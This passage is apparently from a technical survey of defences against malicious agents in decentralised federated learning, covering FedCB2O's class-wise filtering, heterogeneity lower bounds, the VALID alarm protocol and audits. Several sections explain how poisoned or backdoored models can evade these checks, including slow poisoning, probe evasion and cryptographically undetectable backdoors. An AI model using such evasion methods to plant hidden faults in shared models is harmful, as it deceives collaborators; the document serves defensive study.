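The formal version assumes that every agent belongs to exactly one cluster and that all agents in a cluster draw data from the same distribution. Real agents rarely fit this assumption. A hospital's patients might match one neighbour's in age and another's in disease. The assumption also does not help the honest peer without Os unless enough similar peers exist to form a cluster. The FedCB2O experiment satisfied the assumption by construction, since benign agents in a cluster received random shares of the same images.

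Even then, each agent measures a slightly different loss because its sample is finite. García Trillos and colleagues treat the difference as a small perturbation of the cluster's true loss, but they have not yet analysed this case. The perturbation may not be small for filtering. With the same standard deviation of 1 per image, a comparison of two models' average losses on 100 images is off by about 0.1, which is more than the 0.064 by which the poisoned model's average loss exceeded a good model's in the earlier example.

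### The agent's own model as a reference

FedCB2O's comparison with the agent's own model is misleading if that model is unusually weak or unusually strong in some class.

Suppose the agent's model gives the correct label a probability of only 20% on Os, perhaps because it has already averaged in some poisoned models. Its loss on Os is then 1.61. The severely poisoned model, with a loss of 3.22, gets a $G_j$ of 1.6 instead of 3.0, and a good model gets about 1.6 by chance with two images per class. The mildly poisoned model, with a loss of 0.71, looks like an improvement, and for now it is. But the agent needs benign models to recover fully, and it can no longer tell them apart from the attacker's.

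Strength in one class causes a different problem. An agent with many Os might have a loss of 0.05 on them, while all its peers have 0.50. Every peer's $G_j$ is then at least 0.45. This equal penalty leaves the weights unchanged, but $G_j$ depends only on the worst class, so a fault that raises a peer's loss by 0.40 in another class no longer affects its score.

An agent could instead compare its peers' models with a second model that it trains only on its own data. Attackers could not poison this reference by sending models, but training it would roughly double the agent's work. The reference would also be weak in any class where the agent has few examples, which is where the agent most needs help from others.

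### A limit that no algorithm can avoid

A better criterion could solve some of these problems, but heterogeneous data also limit what any algorithm can do. Suppose 50 agents have to agree on one number, and the algorithm is given the number of malicious agents, 15, but not their identities. Each agent has a preferred value, and its loss is half the squared distance from that value to the number chosen. Thirty-five agents report 0 as their preferred value, and 15 report 1.

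If the 15 are attackers, the best answer for the honest agents is 0. But they may be honest agents with unusual data, with the attackers being 15 of those reporting 0, and then the best answer is 15/35, or 0.43. Since the reports are the same in both cases, the algorithm has to give the same answer. The safest choice is halfway between, at 0.21, which leaves the honest agents' average loss 0.023 above the minimum in either case.

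Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove a general limit with an argument of this kind. They consider learning with a server, where the aim is to minimise $L_H$, the average loss of the honest agents $H$. They measure heterogeneity by how much the gradients of the honest agents' losses $L_i$ differ, and require that for every model

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \le \zeta^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2$$

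The constant $\zeta$, which they write as $G$, limits how much honest agents disagree at the best common model, where $\nabla L_H$ is zero. The constant $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows away from that model. If $f$ of $n$ agents are malicious and $\mu$ measures how strongly $L_H$ curves, an algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot \zeta^2$$

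In the example with 50 agents, $\mu = 1$, $B = 0$ and $\zeta^2 = 0.245$, and the formula gives 0.023. If $B^2$ were 1, the algorithm would fail completely once a third of the agents were malicious, instead of half. With 15 malicious agents out of 50, the minimum error would also be four times as high for the same $\zeta$. Longer training does not reduce the minimum error, because the uncertainty is about which agents are honest.

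Karimireddy, He and Jaggi gave an earlier bound in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). As *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) states it, the expected error is at least of order $(f/n)\,\zeta^2/\mu$ for a class of strongly convex problems. This bound has no $B$. Allouah and colleagues added $B$ because the disagreement between agents has no fixed upper limit even in ordinary least-squares regression. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives another lower bound using only two honest agents, whose gradients at the best common model are equal and opposite. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* also finds that tuning the step size and momentum does not remove the heterogeneity term from its own error bound, although momentum reduces the noise from random batches.

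These limits describe the worst case, and results in practice can be better. Allouah and colleagues tested a robust form of gradient descent on a regression task with three malicious agents and seven honest ones, each of which had a single data point. The method still learned successfully, even though the data were almost as heterogeneous as possible.

The theorem also does not apply directly to an agent that filters with its own data. The server in the theorem has no data and must produce one model for everyone, whereas the agent has at least one honest participant to rely on, itself. If only its own loss matters, it can avoid all malicious influence by training alone. CB2O's theorem can allow a malicious majority for a similar reason, since it assumes that all benign agents have the same loss and can measure it. But an agent that needs to learn a class it has no examples of cannot check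 what its peers send about that class, so it faces the same uncertainty as the server. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) examines the case without a server and derives conditions under which cooperation still helps despite malicious agents.

### VALID: an alarm instead of a forced result

Most of the designs so far produce a model even when the evidence about peers is ambiguous. Bakshi and colleagues proposed a different goal in May 2024. In their protocol, VALID, the agents train without a filter, then check whether the result is consistent with honest behaviour. If it is not, they raise an alarm.

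All agents have to know in advance a limit $\delta$ on how heterogeneous honest data can be. At the best common model $\theta^*$ for all $n$ agents, the agents' gradients cancel out, and their average squared length must not exceed the limit:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \lVert \nabla L_i(\theta^*) \rVert^2 \le \delta$$

During training, each agent sends its model and gradient to its neighbours and averages the models it receives. The agents then run two kinds of check:

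- **Consistency of messages.** Agents verify that each neighbour sent the same model to everyone and computed it correctly from the messages it had received. To save communication, they compare short digital fingerprints of the messages. They reveal the keys for computing these only after everyone has published a first set, so an attacker cannot tailor his messages to match.
- **Consistency with the limit.** Agents estimate everyone's final gradient from the last rounds. They raise an alarm if the gradients do not roughly cancel out, or if their average squared length is above $\delta$ by more than a small tolerance.

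An agent that detects a problem tells its neighbours, who pass the alarm on. The agents can then switch to a more cautious algorithm or stop training and look for the attacker.

For strongly convex losses, Bakshi and colleagues prove that without attackers, VALID reaches the best common model as fast as ordinary decentralised training. With attackers, each honest agent ends up with either an admissible model or an alarm. A model is admissible if it would be the best common model for some data that the malicious agents could have had within the limit $\delta$. The theorem requires only that the honest agents remain connected to one another without the malicious ones, not that they form a majority.

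The definition has to be this generous because an attacker can follow the protocol perfectly while using data of his choice, which makes him indistinguishable from an honest agent with unusual data. Bakshi and colleagues also prove that any protocol that works reliably without attackers must, under suitable conditions, let attackers steer it to any admissible model without raising an alarm. The damage attackers can do therefore grows with the limit $\delta$, but lowering $\delta$ causes false alarms. In the example where agents choose a number, if all 35 honest agents prefer 0, 15 attackers can raise the honest agents' average loss by up to $0.21\,\delta$.

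Label flipping is an attack of this kind. The attacker trains on relabelled data but otherwise follows the protocol, so his messages pass the first check. His gradients may also pass the second, because only one class out of many is mislabelled. VALID is better suited to attackers who tamper with parameters or send different models to different neighbours.

The experiment tested only tampering, with one of the 20 agents adding random noise to its model before sending it. VALID's model became worse as the noise increased, while UBAR and the median rule were almost unaffected. However, VALID's check could detect the attack. The test used a neural network, which the theorem does not cover. Bakshi and colleagues set the sensitivity of the check to the highest value that gave no false alarm in a run without attackers, but in a real network, no run is known to be free of attackers. A malicious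 agent can also trigger the alarm deliberately and so stop the training as often as it likes.

### What the remedies cost

Holding out more examples for validation leaves fewer for training, which Lanier and colleagues call "a real labeled-data cost". Random errors fall only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving them takes four times as many examples. The agent could instead test peers on all 500 of its images, which would provide about ten per class and lower the typical penalty for a good model from 1.6 to 0.7. But the agent's own model would have an unfair advantage on the images it was trained on.

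Agents could also share validation examples, as they do in Basil, where each agent gives up some privacy. An attacker could add mislabelled examples to the shared set or train a poisoned model to do well on it. PoCQ avoids using a shared validation set.

Sharing class-wise losses would reveal less than sharing images. If the 35 benign agents in a FedCB2O cluster all tested the same model and pooled their results, they would have about 75 images per class, and the random error in each class would fall from 0.71 to 0.12. An agent with no images of the letter O could use the others' results for that class. The extra communication is only 47 numbers per model. But malicious agents could report false losses. Taking the median of the reports would limit their influence only if most reports were honest, so FedCB2O would no longer work without an honest majority. The agents would also need to verify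 that the sender had given them all the same model.

Agents might instead publish how many examples of each class they have, so that others would not reject a model for failing on a class missing from its training data. However, a label flipper could then claim to have no Os, and honest counts can be sensitive, for instance when they show which diseases a clinic treats. In LNTrust, each agent estimates a neighbour's class distribution without relying on reported counts, using the labels that the neighbour's model predicts on unlabelled images. This still does not distinguish a flipper from a benign agent that has no Os, because both agents' models very rarely predict O.

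Another approach reduces the differences between models before combining them. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing, in which the server averages small random groups of models and applies a robust rule to the group averages. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all, and that one malicious member can control its group's average. If 15 of 50 models are malicious and each group has two members, attackers may control 15 of the 25 averages, a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* had better results by averaging each model with those most similar to it.

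Personalised models avoid the conflict over a common model, because each agent or cluster looks for the model that suits its own data. But each agent then learns from fewer peers. LNTrust limits this drawback by combining predictions instead of parameters, and during training an agent relies less on its neighbours when they do worse than its own model on its classes. However, the neighbours must remain available after training, because the agent still has to query them. Attackers can also more easily become a large share of a smaller cluster. If all 30 attackers in the FedCB2O experiment had trained on upright images, they would have made up 46% of that cluster instead of 30%.

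## Poisoned models that pass the second test

An agent with many correctly labelled examples of every class can still accept a poisoned model. Its criterion may measure the wrong thing, the attacker may have trained the model to pass the test, or the agent's own model may already contain the fault. There is also a proof that no efficient test can find certain backdoors.

### A backdoor under the class-wise criterion

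FedCB2O's criterion compares class-wise losses on clean examples, and a backdoor can leave all of these losses unchanged. Suppose 6 of an agent's 20 downloaded models contain a backdoor but otherwise perform exactly like the 14 benign ones. All 20 get the same $G_j$, so the poisoned models make up 30% of the average, as they would under plain averaging. If the attackers have more data and their models score 0.05 better on $G_j$, each poisoned model gets 1.65 times the weight of a benign one (with $\alpha = 10$), and the poisoned share rises to 41%.

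Pan and Tang's experiments show that tests on clean data can reveal little about poisoning. On medical abstracts, with plain averaging in the hub network, the attack success rate rose from 39% to 59% when the share of malicious agents went from 10% to 30%, while accuracy on clean text fell only from 71.5% to 71.1%. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell by five points, but an agent cannot tell from a lower average which neighbour caused it.

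Label flipping can pass the second test in a similar way if the fault affects only part of a class. Suppose a model fails on an unusual form of the letter O that makes up 5% of all Os, and its loss on those is 3.0 higher. Its class-wise loss rises by only 0.15, and the model keeps 22% of a good model's weight. If the unusual form makes up 2% of Os, the model keeps 55%. The class average dilutes the fault, just as the overall average dilutes a fault in one class. An agent could divide its classes into smaller groups, but it would have to guess which groups matter and have examples of each. Pan and Tang cite earlier work on backdoors that respond only to rare inputs, which few validation sets would contain.

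As García Trillos and colleagues acknowledge, other attacks may need a different $G$, but the agent has to choose one before it knows what the attacker will do.

### What several criteria cost

An agent that does not know the type of attack can use several criteria at once. Abed and colleagues reason that random noise makes an update longer, while reversing its sign changes its direction but not its length, so neither length nor direction alone exposes both attacks.

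The extra computation is manageable for small models. In the FedCB2O experiment, an agent tests 20 models on 100 images each, or 2,000 runs per round. It also trains on 400 images five times over, and each training step takes about three times as much computation as a run because it includes computing gradients. Testing therefore adds about a third to the computation used for training. The image audit of Pan and Tang needs at most 39 runs per model, which would add up to another 13%. Pan and Tang consider auditing every neighbour in every round too computationally demanding for large models.

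False alarms are a more serious drawback. Suppose benign models' scores on each criterion are independent and normally distributed, and an attack raises a model's score on one criterion by two standard deviations. With that criterion alone and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the agent detects the attack 64% of the time. Now suppose it adds three criteria that this attack doesn't affect. If each criterion has a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent rejects 19% of benign models. If it raises the thresholds to keep the total at 5%, it detects the attack only 43% of the time. It also detects 43% of attacks that raise only one of the other three scores by as much, compared with the 5% it would detect by chance using the first criterion alone. Adding the criteria is therefore worthwhile only if the agent has no idea which attack to expect.

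A false alarm also costs more than one model. Abed and colleagues point out that an honest agent takes its data with it when the others exclude it permanently. Rejections can weaken the network too, as the convergence theorem of Pan and Tang suggests. For $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, it bounds the average squared gradient of the overall loss by three terms, up to constant factors:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}} + \frac{1}{T(1-\rho_{\text{nom}})^2} + \frac{q\,C^2}{(1-\rho_{\text{err}})^2}$$

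$\rho_{\text{nom}}$ is close to 1 when information spreads slowly through the network. If the loss of links raises it from 0.5 to 0.9, the second term becomes 25 times as large. The third term is the attackers' contribution, which depends on their share $q$, the largest change $C$ they can inject, and how well the injected fault persists from round to round, measured by $\rho_{\text{err}}$. More training shrinks the first two terms but not the third. An agent that rejects too few models therefore has a permanent error, and one that rejects too many learns slowly.

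Pan and Tang do not report how often their audit rejected benign models, so it is hard to say where the audit falls between these extremes. When they raised the trust threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, the attack success rate went up in some settings and down in others, mostly by less than the variation between runs.

In a bi-level filter, the agent must also combine its criteria into a single $G$. If it adds them, an attacker with plenty of data can offset a bad audit result with unusually low class-wise losses. Using the worst score prevents this, but the agent then needs a common scale for quantities as different as loss and kurtosis.

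### An attacker who knows the criterion

Pan and Tang simulated attackers who had prepared for older filters but not for the audit. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on traffic signs in the hub network.

| Malicious agents | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Audit, auditors placed deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23.8 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 49.1 | 43.2 | 18.9 | 1.8 |
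| 30% | 59.9 | 67.2 | 26.9 | 4.1 |

Krum was no better than plain averaging here because the attackers could imitate the models it favours. The audit did far better, but in a fair test, each defence would face an attacker who had trained against it.

Such a test would probably be harder on some criteria than on others. Distance from other models is only a symptom of poisoning, and an attacker can remove it while leaving the model poisoned. The class-wise loss measures the harm itself, so in the earlier 47-class example a label flipper could keep half of a good model's weight only by misclassifying nothing. Knowing the criterion doesn't help him much unless he switches to a different kind of harm, such as a backdoor. Extreme neurons and confidence on nonsense inputs are also symptoms. Pan and Tang argue that an attacker who hides one symptom will produce another, but they did not run an attack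 that tried to hide one.

They rely instead on keeping the probes secret. Secrecy helps if the attacker's model still reacts suspiciously to a noticeable share of possible probes. Suppose that share is 1%, each audit uses six random probes, and a single suspicious reaction exposes the model. The model would have a 94% chance of passing one audit, but only a 40% chance of passing 15 in a row. If the attacker reduced the share to 0.1%, the chance of passing all 15 would rise to 91%. He doesn't need to know the exact probes to do this, only what kind of inputs the auditors use, and the audit's code is public.

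The three attacks that PoCQ mostly missed are all older than PoCQ, so an attacker who knew its actual limits should do at least as well.

### How the December 2024 bound limits him

The theorem of García Trillos and colleagues covers attackers who know the criterion. In the proof, they separate poisoned models whose $G$ is almost as good as the target's from those whose $G$ is clearly worse.

For the first kind, they assume that a model with a nearly perfect score must be nearly the right model. Let $\tilde\theta$ be a model very close to the target that scores at least as well as any other model nearby. Then every model $\theta$ in this neighbourhood has to satisfy

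$$\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert \le \frac{1}{\eta}\bigl(G(\theta) - G(\tilde\theta)\bigr)^{\nu}$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\nu$ describe how steeply $G$ rises. With $\eta = 1$ and $\nu = 1/2$, for example, a model whose $G$ is within 0.01 of the best model's lies within 0.1 of that model. An attacker who stays within this tolerance can therefore shift the consensus point by at most about 0.1, however many models he sends.

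If he accepts a worse score, his models can lie further away but lose weight. Suppose $G$ rises by $K$ for each unit of distance $x$. A model's pull on the average is then proportional to its distance times its weight, $x\,e^{-\alpha K x}$, which is never more than

$$\frac{1}{e\,\alpha K}$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 50 cuts the maximum pull of such a model to a fifth. García Trillos and colleagues use a similar calculation to show that models very far from the target do little damage.

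Both limits assume that $G$ rises in every direction in which an attacker could do harm. If the criterion uses only clean examples, an attacker can change the parameters so that a trigger works while $G$ stays the same. In that direction $K$ is zero, so the second formula sets no limit on the attacker's pull. The first inequality also fails, because a model with a perfect score can be some distance from the target.

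Even where the premise holds, the theorem limits how far a benign agent's parameters end up from the target, but not how often an attack succeeds. Swapping O and zero in the earlier example moved the model by only 9% of its length, so if a defender accepts moderate accuracy in the theorem's sense, a model with a serious fault could still fall within the permitted distance.

### When the agent's own model has the fault

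FedCB2O compares each received model with the agent's own, so the comparison does not reveal a fault that both share. If a poisoned model has a loss of 3.2 on Os and the agent's own loss rises from 0.2 to 3.2, the difference falls from 3.0 to zero.

A good benign model should stand out here, because its loss on Os is 3.0 lower than the agent's, but $G_j$ doesn't count such gains. If all the models are equally good on the other classes, the benign model scores zero, just as the poisoned one does, and the agent gives them the same weight.

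The agent can still recover from this tie. It falls back on plain averaging, and if 14 of its 20 downloads are benign, the average will probably classify Os better than the agent's own model does. Once the agent's loss on Os is 0.3 below that of the poisoned models, their weight drops to 5% of a benign model's, and recovery speeds up. But if the attackers have more data and their models do better on the other classes, those models outweigh the benign ones at the start, and recovery may never begin.

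In the delayed-start experiment of García Trillos and colleagues, agents recovered, but their models were probably only partly poisoned when the criterion was switched on, since agents could still recognise some Os even after a full run of FedCBO. An agent that starts with a fully poisoned model and has few Os to train on could do much worse. It might not recover from a backdoor at all, since some backdoors are designed to survive local training, according to earlier work cited by Pan and Tang.

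A moving reference also makes slow poisoning possible. Suppose every benign agent has the same extra loss $y$ in the attacked class, and the poisoned models are always worse than the benign ones by a small amount $\delta$. If poisoned models have a share $s$ of the total weight and losses average roughly in proportion, averaging raises the extra loss to $y + s\delta$. Local training then removes a fraction $r$ of it. The extra loss settles at

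$$y = \frac{1-r}{r}\,s\,\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.07$, each poisoned model keeps half the weight of a benign one, so 6 among 20 receive 18% of the total weight. If training removes 30% of the fault per round, the extra loss settles at about 0.03, which is harmless. If training removes only 2%, it settles at 0.6, enough to lower the probability of the correct label from 80% to 44%. The criterion never strongly signals an attack, because the poisoned models are always just 0.07 worse than the agent's own. Local training limits the damage. An agent could also compare its current model with a copy from many rounds ago, which would reveal the accumulated change.

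Pan and Tang assumed the 30% rate for backdoors when they tested their contagion model. The model ranked agents by contamination moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.49 on text and 0.68 on traffic signs, where 1 is a perfect match. But they did not measure the rate directly, and it may not apply to flipped labels.

Their audit has a different weakness, its reliance on the median neighbour. Suppose five neighbours have entropy anomalies of 0.10, 0.12, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, and the last three are poisoned. The median is 0.60 and the median distance from it is 0.10, so the two clean models have $Z$ scores of 5.0 and 4.8, while no poisoned model exceeds 1. This can happen even if most neighbours are benign, because a benign neighbour that has averaged in a poisoned model can also have a high entropy anomaly. An audit that begins after the poison has spread may therefore penalise the agents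 whose models are still clean.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better criteria cannot solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a company that trains a model for a client and plants a backdoor in it. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can alter an input slightly to get the answer they want. The paper proves two results about whether the client can detect the backdoor.

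The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The model behaves abnormally only when the input contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm that only runs the model can find an input on which the model's output differs from the clean version's. But someone who examines the model's parameters might notice the part that checks signatures.

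The second result holds even if the client can examine all the parameters and the training data. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it covers only some simple models, in which a fixed random layer feeds a trained output layer. It does not cover ordinary deep networks, where training changes every layer.

The first result rules out robustness criteria that an agent can efficiently compute from a model's outputs. If such a criterion $G$ reliably gave these backdoored models a worse score than clean ones, the agent could use it to detect the backdoor, which the proof shows is impossible. The margin that Theorem 2.2 assumes therefore cannot exist for any such criterion, including class-wise losses and the entropy of answers to secret probes, however much data the agent has. Criteria computed from a model's internals, such as activation kurtosis, are covered only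 by the second result.

Some backdoors can still be detected despite the proofs. The audit caught most of the backdoors it was tested on, and a typical attacker will probably use a method that leaves traces. The proofs also apply to a client who uses the model as delivered, whereas an agent in decentralised learning averages it with others. Checking a signature requires an exact calculation, which averaging with 19 ordinary models would probably break. If the agents have agreed on an architecture, it may have no room for the signature check. For models with a random layer, the agents could generate that layer together from a public source of randomness, so that no single agent could tamper with it.

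Averaging protects the agent less when one model gets nearly all the weight. This can happen in FedCB2O if the agent has few validation images, and it always happens in Basil, where each agent continues training from a single received model.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves its parameters, and any backdoor in them, unchanged. This makes the network larger, so agents that have agreed on an architecture would normally notice. An agent could also train a model from scratch on its own data, but it would lose everything it had learned from its peers.

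As a compromise, an agent can learn from its peers' answers instead of their parameters, as agents do during training in LNTrust. It runs a received model on ordinary inputs and trains its own model on the results. The first kind of undetectable backdoor should not spread this way, because the agent cannot find an input on which the backdoored model differs from a clean one, so it gets the same answers from either. This does not help against label flipping, where the answers to ordinary inputs are wrong. An agent that keeps consulting its neighbours after training, as in LNTrust, would expose itself to the backdoor again, because users' inputs might contain the trigger.

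*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the correct answer is a linear function $f$ of the input, the user can find $f(x)$ by picking a random $r$, running the model on $x + r$ and on $r$, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Each input is random on its own, so a trigger hidden in $x$ has almost no chance of working. The paper extends the idea to polynomials and some other functions. The method requires the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure of this kind, and nobody has shown that the labels of handwritten letters or traffic signs do.
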